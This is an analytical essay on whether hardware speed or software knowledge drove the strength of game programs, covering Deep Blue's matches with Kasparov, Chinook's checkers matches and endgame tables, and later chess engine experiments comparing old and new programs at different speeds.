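Deep Blue searched some lines much deeper than others. The software gave credit to a line whenever a player had only one good move or had to answer a serious threat. Once one side's credit passed two plies, the search went at least one ply further along that line, and the longest lines ran to about 40 plies. The team estimated that these extensions reduced the search depth on all the other lines by about two plies. Because each ply takes six times the work, the team gave up the equivalent of a 36-fold increase in speed, or about five doublings,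 for a better search algorithm. They chose this method after Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to the chess master Mike Valvo, who had calculated further ahead than the machine. But they published no measurement of how much strength the extensions added.

Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns. To judge the rooks, for example, the chip scanned the board one column at a time and looked up a value based on whether pawns blocked the column, whether enemy pieces guarded its far end, how many rooks were on it and how close it was to the centre. Another rule, which Campbell and colleagues call critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, gave a rook about half the value of an open column if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. They set most of the values by hand, but raised those for the pawns sheltering the king after an automatic method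 that learned from experts' preferences showed they were too low.

Deep Blue's stored moves also came from people. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with help from three other grandmasters, built an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Beyond the book, the machine used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. It added a bonus of up to half a pawn to a move's score if strong players had chosen the move often, recently and with good results. None of the opening preparation aimed at Kasparov came up in the 1997 match, and the endgame tables played no critical part.

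### What one doubling of speed could explain

Kasparov won the first match, in February 1996, by 4–2. For the rematch in May 1997, the team increased the number of chips from 216 to 480 and made each chip about 25 percent faster. It also redesigned the evaluation function, expanding it from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed problems seen in the 1996 games and in test games against Benjamin. Campbell and colleagues write that they considered the search acceptable and spent "the vast majority" of the time between the matches on evaluation.

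Halfhill (July 1997) gave the opposite explanation in *Searching for Deep Blue*, an article for the computer magazine *BYTE*. He acknowledged the work on the program and Kasparov's poor form, but argued that the doubling of speed made the difference. The figures from the previous section allow a rough check.

Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6 against Kasparov in 1996, which corresponds to a deficit of about 120 Elo points, and 3.5 out of 6 in 1997, which corresponds to a lead of about 60, so its result improved by about 180 points. At the team's own rate of 100 points per doubling of speed, the doubling between the matches would explain a little over half of that. But that rate came from games Belle played against itself at shallow search depths, and Fritz gained only 84 points from searching a twelfth ply. If each extra ply takes six times as much work, doubling the speed adds about 0.39 of a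 ply. At Fritz's rate, that is worth roughly 33 points, less than a fifth of the improvement.

A simple model can estimate how these gains would affect the result. Suppose Deep Blue's true expected score in 1996 was one third, and treat each game as two tosses of a biased coin, each worth half a point. This predicts draws in 44 percent of games, close to the actual 5 out of 12 over the two matches. The 1996 machine, unchanged, would then win a six-game rematch about 7 percent of the time. Doubling its speed raises that chance to 12 percent if the doubling is worth 33 rating points, and to 31 percent if it is worth 100. A machine exactly as strong as Kasparov would win 39 percent of such matches. Doubled speed alone could therefore have produced the victory, but only with some luck.

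The matches were too short to support anything firmer. In 1997 Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. Its score of 58 percent has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so by the usual rough calculation its true strength could be anywhere from 140 rating points below Kasparov's to 310 above. Deep Blue's score rose by 25 percentage points between the two matches, with a standard error of about 21, so the results alone do not establish that the second machine was stronger than the first. Hsu calculated a performance rating of about 2,875 from the 1997 match and warned against taking it seriously.

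Rating points may also understate the value of knowledge in a match against a human. A human can find a program's weakness and keep exploiting it, so the program can lose several games because of one gap in its knowledge. Hsu's example is Cray Blitz, a program on a Cray supercomputer, which lost 4–0 to the International Master David Levy in 1984 although the two were of comparable strength. He gives the same reason for Kasparov's wins in the last two games of the 1996 match. He therefore made it a higher priority to fit as much chess knowledge as possible onto the chip than to make it fast.

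### The test with a slowed chip

The closest thing to a controlled experiment happened by accident. In early 1997 Hsu's team was testing a single new chip that ran at 70 percent of its clock speed and, because of a hardware bug, at only 10 to 20 percent of its normal efficiency. It searched about 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second, or 7 to 14 percent of its regular speed. The fastest commercial chess program searched at about the same speed on a PC with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro processor. The chip won all ten games it played against two of the leading commercial programs on such a PC.

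Hsu concluded with about 95 percent confidence that the slowed chip was at least 200 rating points stronger than the programs. If the lead were exactly 200 points and no game could be drawn, the chance of ten straight wins would be 0.76^10, or about 6 percent. Because the programs searched about as many positions as the chip, Hsu could attribute the lead to better chess knowledge. According to Fotland, Hsu credited the result to the team's work on avoiding the typical weaknesses of chess computers.

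The team played 30 more games against the commercial programs, some with a single chip and some with Deep Blue Jr., which had 24. Over all 40 games, the chess chips scored 95 percent, which Hsu converts into a rating lead of 300 to 500 points, depending on the formula. This larger lead is weaker evidence about knowledge, because Deep Blue Jr. searched far more positions than the PC. Hsu also says the rating does not reflect real playing strength, because the chips kept exploiting the same few positional weaknesses in the commercial programs.

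Even in the first ten games, which matched the number of positions searched per second, Hsu's chip did more computation, because its work on one position was equivalent to up to 40,000 ordinary instructions. A 180 MHz Pentium Pro could complete at most three instructions per clock cycle, or 540 million a second. At 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second, a program on that PC had at most about 1,500 to 3,900 instructions for each position, so the chip was doing perhaps ten times as much work per position.

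If the PC had run the chip's search and evaluation in software, at 40,000 instructions per position, it would have searched about 13,500 positions a second. The slowed chip searched 10 to 26 times as many, an advantage of 3.4 to 4.7 doublings. At 100 points per doubling, that is 340 to 470 points, enough to account for the whole lead. But the instruction count is uncertain. Fotland's notes of the 1998 talk give 10,000 per position, and Hsu and colleagues estimated only 2,000 to 3,000 in their 1995 paper, for an earlier design of the chip. At 10,000 instructions, the chip's hidden advantage falls to between 140 and 270 points, and some of the lead probably came from knowledge. At 2,000 to 3,000, the hidden advantage mostly disappears.

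The test therefore shows that Deep Blue judged each position better than the commercial programs, but not that it made better use of a given amount of computation. Campbell and colleagues explain that in a software program every new feature takes time to compute, so a better evaluation function can make the program weaker by slowing it down. Deep Blue's chip took a fixed time to evaluate a position, however many features the evaluation included. The team could therefore add thousands of features that a commercial programmer might reasonably have left out, so the hardware deserves part of the credit for the program's knowledge.

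### What the smaller machine reveals

Deep Blue Jr.'s results give some evidence about the effect of knowledge separately from the number of chips. Before the 1996 match, a version with 24 of the older chips scored 2.5 points out of 6 against three grandmasters. Before the 1997 match, a version with 24 of the new chips scored 3 out of 4 against two other grandmasters, Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde. Each new chip was only about 25 percent faster, a third of a doubling, which would produce a much smaller rise than the one from 42 to 75 percent. This suggests that the new evaluation function was responsible for much of the improvement, but there were only ten games, against different opponents.

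The new Deep Blue Jr. also had the same evaluation function as the full 1997 machine but only a twentieth of the chips. Hsu reports that it scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, which he converts into a rating above 2,700, among the top ten players in the world. The full machine's performance rating was at most about 175 points higher. If both figures were accurate, Deep Blue with 95 percent fewer chips would probably have lost to Kasparov but could still have beaten nearly everyone else. The grandmasters had little at stake in these games, though. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (1996), the team's programmer Joseph Hoane said that grandmasters do not give their best "unless there's money on the line".

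Removing 95 percent of the chips hurt performance less than one might expect because the full machine used them inefficiently. Campbell and colleagues found that 24 chips searched 7 times as fast as one chip in positions with many forcing lines and 18 times as fast in quiet ones, an efficiency of 30 and 75 percent. Indirect evidence suggested that the full machine's efficiency was about 8 percent in forcing positions and 12 percent in quiet ones. Its 480 chips therefore searched about as fast as 38 to 58 perfectly efficient ones, or three to five times as fast as Deep Blue Jr. The main bottleneck was the single processor that handed out work to the others.

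### Speed the team left unused

Hsu estimated that more software work could have made the 1997 machine two to four times as fast. The team hardly touched the parallel search code between the 1996 and 1997 matches, and worked on chess knowledge instead. They evidently expected time spent on evaluation to add more strength than the same time spent on speed. But the machine already searched 100 million positions a second, so their choice does not imply that this existing speed mattered less than the knowledge.

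The team could also have run Deep Blue on a larger machine. In the 1996 interview, the project's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said that IBM had a 128-node machine in the same building, four times the size of the one Deep Blue had just used. The team had not used it because it was expensive and would have stopped all other research in the building. Tan thought a machine of that size or larger would have made victory certain. That was probably too optimistic, because the parallel search was inefficient and each doubling of speed helped less than the last.

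Deep Blue also did not use null-move pruning, which was then becoming standard in chess programs. Campbell and colleagues had seen too little evidence for such methods to build them into the chip. They planned to support null-move search through an extra programmable circuit but ran out of time. *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999) reports that Hsu told an audience at Microsoft in 1999 that a machine with enough speed and good extensions did not need null-move pruning. The team conceded in its later paper, however, that pruning might have improved the search significantly. If that is right, a better algorithm could have reached the same depth with far fewer positions, and 126 million positions a second overstates the computing power needed to beat Kasparov.

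### Kasparov's part in the result

Kasparov's mistakes affected the score at least as much as any plausible change in the hardware would have. He won the first game but resigned the second in a position that he could have drawn by giving check repeatedly (Schaeffer and Plaat 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). He drew the fourth game after missing at least one win. In the sixth, he made a well-known opening error on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves. If he had drawn the second game, the match would have ended 3–3, and if he had also won the fourth, he would have won the match 3.5–2.5. Schaeffer and Plaat believe that Kasparov played the better chess. But Deep Blue also missed chances, and could have drawn the first game by looking a few plies further.

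Accounts of the last game differ. Schaeffer and Plaat suppose that Kasparov played two moves in the wrong order. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he knew that his move allowed a strong piece sacrifice but assumed that the sacrifice was not in Deep Blue's opening book. If the second account is right, he lost the deciding game by misjudging what people had stored in the machine, and its speed and evaluation function mattered little.

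Kasparov suspected human intervention, mainly because of a quiet bishop move in the second game. He thought only the world's best players could find it, yet the machine then overlooked an easy draw. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of its usual three because its first choice, a queen move that won material, looked worse as the search went deeper. It missed the draw because the draw lay a few plies beyond its search. Finding the bishop move took both deep search and an evaluation function that could weigh material against position. In his 2017 memoir, which dkl (2021) quotes in the forum thread *Deep Blue*, Kasparov withdrew the suspicion and wrote that he owed the team an apology. He also wrote that within five years commercial programs on standard servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves.

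Kasparov had stronger grounds for complaining that IBM was both his opponent and the organiser of the match, and that he had no games by the new machine to study, while the team had his entire career. He prepared for a typical chess computer, choosing quiet positions and openings that he seldom played. *Deep Blue rediscovered* (Sadler, 2024) adds that facing a large team of grandmasters probably unsettled him. In 1989 the team had calculated that Kasparov's knowledge of Deep Thought's games was worth 200 rating points to him. By the same calculation, keeping the new Deep Blue's games from him was worth as much as two doublings of speed, although he could still study the six games from 1996.

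### The experiment that nobody ran

Without its chess chips, Deep Blue would have had little chance against Kasparov. Its 30 general-purpose processors could complete at most about 22 billion instructions a second. At 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position, they could have searched between 0.5 and 2 million positions a second, six to eight doublings below the speed Deep Blue reached in the match. Even at 50 rating points per doubling, it would have lost 300 to 400 points. This calculation overstates the chips' share because it credits them with all the time saved in applying the program's chess knowledge. Ablations of a finished program tend to have this bias. Campbell and colleagues decline to pick a main cause. They call the large search capacity, the uneven search depth and the complex evaluation function all critical, and give smaller roles to the databases and the tuning.

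For the improvement from 1996 to 1997, the two matches leave half of the table of speed and knowledge blank.

| | 1996 evaluation function | 1997 evaluation function |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 speed | Lost 2–4 | Never played |
| 1997 speed | Never played | Won 3.5–2.5 |

The team could have nearly filled the empty cells. Software set the weight of each feature, so the programmers could have switched off many of the new features by setting their weights to zero. They could also have run the new chips at the old machine's speed by leaving some of them idle. About 90 games between two versions would have been enough to detect a difference of 50 points. They could have tested the extensions the same way.

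But the team was trying to win a match, and the full 1997 machine played only the six games against Kasparov. Campbell told Scientific American, in *20 Years after Deep Blue*, that he had expected a draw and probably a rematch. IBM decided that it had met its goal and refused Kasparov's request for another match. It later dismantled Deep Blue, as The Conversation reports in *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, so nobody can now run more games on the original machine.

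## Why did faster machines stop helping Chinook?

Like Deep Blue, the checkers program Chinook played two matches against one champion, with better hardware and software in the second. The Chinook team also played copies of the program against each other at different search depths. The results persuaded the team that a faster computer would add little and that further gains had to come from knowledge.

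### Two matches with Tinsley

Marion Tinsley was probably the best checkers player who ever lived. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, counted only seven losses in thousands of games over the last 45 years of Tinsley's life (*Marion Tinsley*, 1996). Tinsley lost two of those seven to Chinook in London in August 1992, but he won four games, drew 33 and kept the title. One of his wins was a forfeit, because Chinook stopped responding in the 18th game and its team resigned a position that published analysis gives as a draw.

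Tinsley resigned from the August 1994 rematch in Boston because of ill health after six draws, and within days doctors found that he had cancer.

The title passing to Chinook does not show that it was the stronger player. In 1992, 33 of 39 games ended in draws. At that rate, six draws in a row would happen 37 percent of the time, whichever player was better. The 1992 score is also weak evidence on its own, because a player would win at least four of six decisive games against an equal opponent about a third of the time. The rest of Tinsley's career is better evidence that he was stronger in 1992.

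Chinook's results against opponents other than Tinsley suggest that it did improve. It lost 7 of 99 tournament and match games in 1992, and 1 of 196 in 1994 and 1995. Four of the 1992 losses were to Tinsley, who played only ten of the later games, so a fair comparison leaves him out. Without him, Chinook lost 3 of about 60 games in 1992 and 1 of about 186 in 1994 and 1995. If the program had not improved, a difference that large would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time.

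### What changed between the matches

| Part of Chinook | 1992 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 8 processors, 256 megabytes of memory | 16 processors, each five times as fast, 1 gigabyte |
| Minimum search depth | 19 plies on average | At least two plies more |
| Endgame tables | About 40 billion positions | 148 billion positions |
| Opening book | | Twelve times as large, and checked by computer |
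| Tactical tables | None | 8 million cases |
| Evaluation function | About two dozen features | Nearly the same features, with errors corrected |

A tenfold increase in speed let Chinook search only two plies deeper, about the gain expected from alpha-beta search. According to *Checkers*, an article Schaeffer wrote in 1991, a position without captures offers about ten moves. With good move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by √10, or about 3.2, so two plies multiply it by ten. Faster processors also could not speed up the whole program, because within a few moves of the start of a game, Chinook spent most of its time waiting to read endgame table entries from disk.

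The growth of the endgame tables is less certain than the speed-up. The team later put the 1992 tables at 40 billion positions, but Schaeffer (1992) says in *Man Versus Machine*, his game-by-game account of the London match, that about 40 percent of the 111 billion positions with four pieces on each side were also ready. That would bring the total to roughly 80 billion, so the tables would have doubled instead of nearly quadrupling.

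The team put the most manual work into the opening book, because it blamed openings for three of the four losses in London (the fourth was a forfeit). Martin Bryant, who wrote the rival program Colossus, supplied a large collection of opening moves, mostly from published books. Chinook spent several months searching every position in it to at least 19 plies and corrected several hundred. The searches also flagged more than 2,000 unusual moves that might surprise an opponent, and people reviewed these by hand and kept fewer than 100 for further study. The team found a new move with good winning chances in each of eight openings. Chinook's only win in its 32-game match against the grandmaster Don Lafferty in January 1995 began with a rarely played move that the team had added to the book two days earlier.

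The tactical tables dealt with a weakness in the evaluation function. In a two-for-one combination, a player gives up one checker and then captures two with a double jump. When the search stopped just before such a combination, the evaluation function badly misjudged the position. The team wrote a program to look for common features in the function's major errors and found that about half came from two-for-one combinations and another quarter from two simpler patterns. Rules for the simpler patterns were easy to write, but a reliable rule for the two-for-one had to consider 28 of the board's 32 squares. The team therefore reduced the problem to 8 million cases, had the computer search each one in advance, and stored each answer as a single bit, which took one megabyte in total. Whenever a position matched a winning case, Chinook searched further before scoring it. These additions cut major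 evaluation errors by about 75 percent.

The team wrote and tuned Chinook's evaluation function by hand, with advice from the checkers expert Norman Treloar. They tried setting its weights automatically, using neural networks and other methods, but hand tuning worked better. The benefit of this knowledge was hard to measure. A thorough revision in 1992 scored 53.5 percent against the previous version, a lead of about 24 rating points, which Schaeffer acknowledged was not statistically significant.

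### Did deeper search stop paying?

To test how much deeper search helped, the team played copies of Chinook against each other, with one searching two plies deeper than the other. The matches ranged from 7 plies against 5 to 21 against 19. The deeper copy's advantage shrank as both searched further. The team concluded that Chinook already searched so deeply that going deeper would gain little, and that improvement "must come through knowledge enhancements rather than machine speed". Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues had made a similar argument in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (1993), based on what they called anecdotal evidence.

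As Fierz pointed out, the matches were too short to establish this. By his calculation, a 40-game match had a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points, so it could not distinguish a true score of 60 percent from 55 percent. His own longer matches agreed with the team's conclusion and are stronger evidence, but he reported them in a forum post without the figures.

Over the weekend in the middle of the London match, the team fixed an error that had made Chinook up to three times slower in some positions. Chinook had won two, lost two and drawn 16 of the first 20 games. After the fix, it won none of the remaining 19, lost two and drew 17. This is only weak evidence that speed no longer mattered much, because the team was also changing other settings from the 29th game onwards, and Tinsley seemed to be taking fewer risks.

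Chinook could have avoided its loss in the fifth game with a faster computer. It followed a weak line from a published book but still had a draw when it made the losing move. A few more minutes of search would have shown the mistake, and Schaeffer wrote that a computer twice as fast would have drawn the game. But he called this argument about speed silly, because deeper search eventually corrects every mistake. The loss can be blamed on either the opening book or the hardware, since fixing either would have prevented it.

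No realistic gain in speed would have prevented some of Chinook's mistakes. In a 1990 exhibition game, Tinsley told Schaeffer that he would regret Chinook's tenth move as soon as Schaeffer had played it. Chinook was searching about 20 plies deep and scored its position as favourable. It would have needed to search 60 plies ahead to see that the move lost. At a factor of 3.2 per ply, the extra 40 plies would take 10²⁰ times as much computation. Tinsley saw the danger because he recognised a long-term plan that Chinook could not stop. In the 1991 article, Schaeffer attributed all of Chinook's few losses against the best players to moves with similarly distant consequences, and wrote that search alone could not solve the problem.

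Fierz offered a different reason for the decline. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and the search soon reaches positions in the endgame tables. He estimated that a program can go wrong only in the first 10 to 20 moves, because after that the tables identify every losing move. Deeper search reaches the tables even earlier. In a game between copies of a program that search 13 and 15 plies, each might have ten moves in which to make a mistake, while copies that search 17 and 19 might have only eight. The deeper copy then has fewer chances to outplay the other, even if two extra plies improve each decision as much as before.

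On this account, deeper search stopped helping partly because the endgame tables provided some of the same information. Fierz inferred that the decline would not appear in chess, where about 100 moves usually pass before the tables matter. But Heinz's matches with Fritz had already shown diminishing returns in chess, so the tables cannot be the whole explanation.

### Building a table backwards

Computers build endgame tables by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works towards the opening. The method labels each position as a win, a loss or a draw for the player to move, using two rules:

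- A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- A position is a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

The computer first settles all positions with one piece, then uses those results for positions with two, and so on. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes the steps for each new table. The computer starts by marking every position "unknown". It then resolves positions with a capture, because captures are compulsory and lead to smaller tables that are already complete. Next it looks up moves that advance the front checker, which lead to parts of the new table that it has already finished. Finally, it goes through the remaining positions repeatedly, applying the two rules.

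Suppose a position offers three moves, and the computer finds on its first pass that one of them leads to a win for the opponent. The position stays unknown. If a later pass shows that the other two moves also lose, the computer marks the position as a loss, and any position from which the opponent can move into it becomes a win for the opponent. The process can take 100 passes or more. When a pass changes nothing, neither player can force a win in the remaining positions, so they are draws.

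The method needs no judgement about checkers, but its results must be checked carefully. After the London match, the team found errors in some of its tables, and Chinook's draw in the first game had depended on one of the wrong values. In the later project, checking took about 40 percent of the computing time.

The tables also do not replace search, because to save space they store only each position's result, without the best move or the number of moves to a win. Schaeffer wrote in 1991 that in some six-piece endings, Chinook could reach a winning position and still fail to find the win with a 25-ply search.

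### Knowledge or stored computation?

The Chinook team often treated the tables as knowledge. Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues (1991), in *Reviving the Game of Checkers*, called knowledge the program's weak point and said the tables made up for much of that weakness. During a game, the tables do serve as knowledge. They evaluate positions, as the evaluation function does, but without its errors, and a good player can evaluate many of the same positions using a few rules. Schaeffer even hoped to replace some of the tables with such rules, which would clearly count as knowledge, so that a few pages of code could stand in for gigabytes of data.

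But computers calculated the contents of the tables, and computing power determined how quickly they could be built. The eight-piece tables took seven years to build according to one of the team's accounts, and four according to another. In 2001 the team rebuilt them in a month, about 50 to 80 times as fast. IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* reports that Schaeffer had suspended the work in 1997 because he lacked the processing power and memory to go further.

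How much of the 1994 program's improvement came from computing power depends on whether its tables count as knowledge or as stored computation. If they are knowledge, the faster computer contributed two plies of little value and knowledge contributed nearly everything else. If they are stored computation, computers supplied about 70 to 110 billion new table entries, the 8 million answers in the tactical tables and months of checking for the opening book. People supplied the published openings, the choice of surprise moves, the evaluation function and the methods for building the tables. Computing power then accounts for a large share of the improvement, and perhaps most of it. Neither classification gives a percentage, because that would require matches in which the 1994 program played with one part removed.

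The Chinook team was probably right that more computing power for search during a game would add little. But faster machines could still make the program stronger by computing more endgame tables beforehand, which it then used as knowledge during play. This worked unusually well in checkers because captures are compulsory. In 1991, a three-minute search from the starting position already reached positions in the tables, whereas Deep Blue's endgame tables played no critical part against Kasparov.

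### Solving the game

The same method eventually removed the need for judgement. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program can play either colour from the starting position and never lose. The proof combined a forward search from the opening with tables covering every position of ten or fewer pieces.

| Method | Positions stored | Positions searched |
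|---|---|---|
| Tables alone | 5 × 10²⁰ | Almost none |
| Search alone, under very optimistic assumptions | None | About 10²¹ |
| The 2007 proof | 3.9 × 10¹³ | About 10¹⁴ |

By combining search with stored tables, the team needed about a ten-millionth of the storage that tables alone would have required and a ten-millionth of the computation that search alone would have required. Stopping each line of search as soon as it reached a position in the tables removed most of the work. The finished tables took up 237 gigabytes, and in the last year of the search the team kept an average of 50 computers running continuously.

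*Checkers Is Solved* says the proof had "little need" for knowledge specific to checkers and relied almost completely on search. In the mid-1990s the same project had concluded that only knowledge could improve Chinook. Both can be true because Chinook had about two minutes per move in a match and could not follow every important line as far as the endgame tables, while the team could spend years on the proof. Human expertise still saved some of that time, though the proof's correctness did not depend on it. The team used a line of play from the checkers literature to direct the early search, and Chinook's evaluation function helped decide which positions to examine next.

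A program that never loses can still play better against people by choosing drawing moves that leave the opponent many more ways to go wrong. The tables give all drawing moves the same value, so Chinook ranked them by searching each drawn position again with the tables switched off and using its evaluation function to judge which side had the easier game. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, considered this improved ability to choose between draws Chinook's biggest software advance in two years. In April 1994 Chinook won three games and drew nine against Derek Oldbury, then the official human world champion. In each win, it had announced a draw before Oldbury made the losing mistake.

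## How much of later chess progress came from faster computers?

Chess programs for ordinary PCs are easier to study than Deep Blue because many old versions still run, and a testing tool can play hundreds of games between two of them overnight. Researchers can therefore test an old and a new program at both an old and a new speed, which the builders of Deep Blue and Chinook never did. They rarely need the old computer, because a program given a tenth of the thinking time on a modern PC plays roughly as it would on a machine a tenth as fast, apart from differences in memory.

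### Two directions, two questions

Christiano's contest has two matches, one with the new program slowed down and one with the old program sped up. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he separates three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. Software adapts to bigger computers because programmers tune a program on the machines they have. A pruning method that saves little in a 6-ply search may save a great deal in a 20-ply search, so nobody looks for it until computers can search 20 plies.

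Slowing the new program down shows how much its ideas would have helped a programmer of the earlier period. If the old program is sped up instead, the match shows how far the old ideas fall short on a modern machine, and the gap includes the gains from newer ideas that help only at high speed. Christiano wanted to forecast what would happen if research on software suddenly grew, so he wanted to separate general improvements from adaptations to faster hardware. Both matches are biased. Hardly anyone optimises modern programs for tiny computers, so the slowed program understates what software could achieve there. The old program may have faults that nobody noticed at the speeds of its day.

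Hippke compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that still used handwritten rules. A team using Stockfish 8 could have won that championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. A team using later hardware instead could have won on far less than a thousandth of that budget, so by this standard hardware had improved much more than software. But software mattered more at the level programs had reached by 2015, because Fritz could barely approach that level on any computer.

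### An old program on a faster computer

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. For each year he chose a good desktop processor that cost less than $1,000. Stockfish searched 10 million positions a second on the 2013 processor and 78 million on the 2021 one, about eight times as many. Eight times as much computation raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points, but it needed about 32 times as much (range 30 to 35) to play as well as Stockfish 13.

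How much of the gap those 189 points closed depends on the rating list. Stockfish's developers, who test new versions against old ones, put the two versions 631 points apart. CCRL, which rates many different programs together, puts them 379 points apart, another sign that matches between related programs exaggerate differences in strength. The faster computer closed 30 percent of the gap by the first figure and 50 percent by the second. Hippke concluded that computing power explained 30 to 50 percent of progress in computer chess and algorithms the rest.

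That conclusion overstates hardware's share, because both gaps compare the two versions on equal computers and so measure only software progress. Someone who replaced Stockfish 3 on the 2013 processor with Stockfish 13 on the 2021 one gained the 189 points from the new machine as well as the software gap. If that gap is about as wide on the faster machine, hardware accounts for 189 of 568 points (33 percent) by CCRL's figures and 189 of 820 (23 percent) by the developers' figures. Counted in doublings, hardware supplied three and software five, so hardware's share is 38 percent.

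The figures also fit together poorly. The first three doublings gained Stockfish 3 about 63 points each, so if 32 times the computation closed the whole 379-point gap, the last two must have gained about 95 each. Returns should have shrunk, as they did in Heinz's matches with Fritz. The likely reason is noise. Hippke's sample run has 100 rounds, and a score from 100 games has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, or about 35 rating points. He also played only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, without opening books or endgame tables. He expected similar results in longer games but did not have time to test them. The two programs also belong to one family, so the result may not hold for a program with a different design.

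Hippke had hoped to go back further. An early version of Fritz would not work with modern testing tools, so he tried Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, against 3,544 for Stockfish 13. Running on a modern computer, Rebel lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. This implies, with 95 percent confidence, that Rebel draws at most about three games in a thousand, which corresponds to a deficit of at least 1,130 points. The ratings already differed by 1,129 points with Rebel on its old Pentium, so the games could not show how much the faster computer helped. Hippke could have slowed Stockfish down until the match was closer, but that would have measured the gain from better software instead.

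A test discussed on TalkChess in October 2025 covers a longer period than the Stockfish one. Fruit 2.1, a leading program of 2005, played an April 2020 version of Stockfish, which did not yet have a neural network. Both ran on one core of a 2020 computer, and Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time. According to Ronald de Man, in the thread *The future of computer chess* (2025), Stockfish crushed it. He estimated that single-core speed grew less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020. On those figures, better software was worth more than ten doublings of computing speed at Stockfish's level of play, and faster cores supplied at most about three. The test did not measure the gain from computers having more cores.

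In the same thread, the programmer Christopher Whittington objected that much of this software progress depended on memory and speed that earlier programmers did not have. De Man replied that the 2020 version would run well on a 2005 computer with 512 megabytes of memory. This answers the objection for 2005, when PCs had plenty of memory for a chess program, but not for the home computers of the 1980s, which had a few dozen kilobytes.

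### A new program on a slower computer

For the opposite match, Hippke slowed Stockfish 8 down in steps in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). He started from its CCRL rating of 3,302 and played it against a copy with half the time, then played that copy against one with half of that, and so on for twelve halvings. The table shows every third step, so each row has an eighth of the computation of the row above.

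| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 62 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 210 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 314 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 813 |

The same eightfold change in speed was worth 62 points at the top of the table and 813 at the bottom, so no single figure for the value of faster hardware can cover the whole history of computer chess. Faster hardware could produce large gains quickly in the 1980s, when programs searched a few thousand positions per move, but an eightfold speed-up on a modern PC adds very little to a program as efficient as Stockfish 8. The individual steps are noisy, and the first ones rest on only 100 games each, but the trend is far larger than the noise.

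Hippke then looked up how fast Stockfish 8 had run on old computers. On a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, it searched 6,200 positions a second. At 22.5 seconds per move, the pace behind the CCRL rating, that is about 140,000 positions per move, which corresponds to a rating of almost 3,000 on Hippke's ladder. Deep Blue's average speed in the 1997 match was about 20,000 times that of the Pentium. Hippke himself concludes more cautiously, estimating that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a PC from 1997, about ten years before the PC programs of the time did. An earlier version of the experiment suggested about 15 years, because he had worked out the old computers' speeds from general processor ratings.

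His matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few, and ratings from computer lists may not match human ratings. The self-play ladder probably makes the slowed versions look weaker than they are. Stockfish 8 would also need changes to run well in an old computer's small memory, and an expert who made them might recover some speed.

Programs on phones provide a similar test against real opponents. In August 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and one draw. It ran on a mobile phone and searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a six-thousandth of Deep Blue's average speed. Its performance rating was about 2,900, higher than Kasparov's rating in 1997, but its opponents were far weaker than Kasparov.

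Albert Silver's *Komodo 8* (2014) reports a match he set up after hearing a grandmaster say that chess programs had improved over ten years only because of faster computers. Komodo 8, a leading program of 2014, ran on a phone, and Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, ran on a desktop PC about 50 times as fast. Komodo won 5–1, with four wins and two draws. Six games are too few to measure the size of its lead, but they make it very likely that eight years of software progress mattered more than the 50-fold difference in speed. Silver worked for ChessBase, which sells Komodo, and had to enter every move by hand. In the games he published, both programs played each opening once as White and once as Black.

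Similar matches had fuelled an argument among chess programmers in the 2008 forum thread *Hardware vs Software*. Robert Hyatt, the author of Crafty, credited hardware with most of the rise in ratings. He asked his opponents to name the techniques since 1995 that had made a large difference, and thought only null-move pruning and late move reductions qualified. Another programmer replied that the effective branching factor had fallen from 4 to 2 since the early 1990s, which cuts the computation for a 20-ply search by a factor of 4²⁰/2²⁰, or about a million. Uri Blass also favoured software but rejected that argument, because a program that prunes more plays worse at the same depth.

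Blass preferred match results. Rybka 3, from 2008, had scored 20–19 and 20–20 on one 1.2 GHz processor against two strong rivals on four 2.4 GHz processors. Those rivals were stronger than Fruit, the leading program of 2005, so he estimated that three years of software progress was worth more than a tenfold increase in computing power. Hyatt and Blass were partly counting different things, since Hyatt counted named techniques and Blass counted everything in the program, including hundreds of small, unnamed corrections.

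### What rating histories can show

Studies of longer periods have to use historical ratings, which mix the effects of hardware and software. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gives an example from the Swedish rating list for chess programs. In 2008 the list's organisers moved to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace estimated that each doubling of the number of cores was worth 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30, which left between 0 and 30 for the faster processors. Rybka 3 took over the top of the list at the same time, so the jump in the leading rating came from both the new hardware and a new program.

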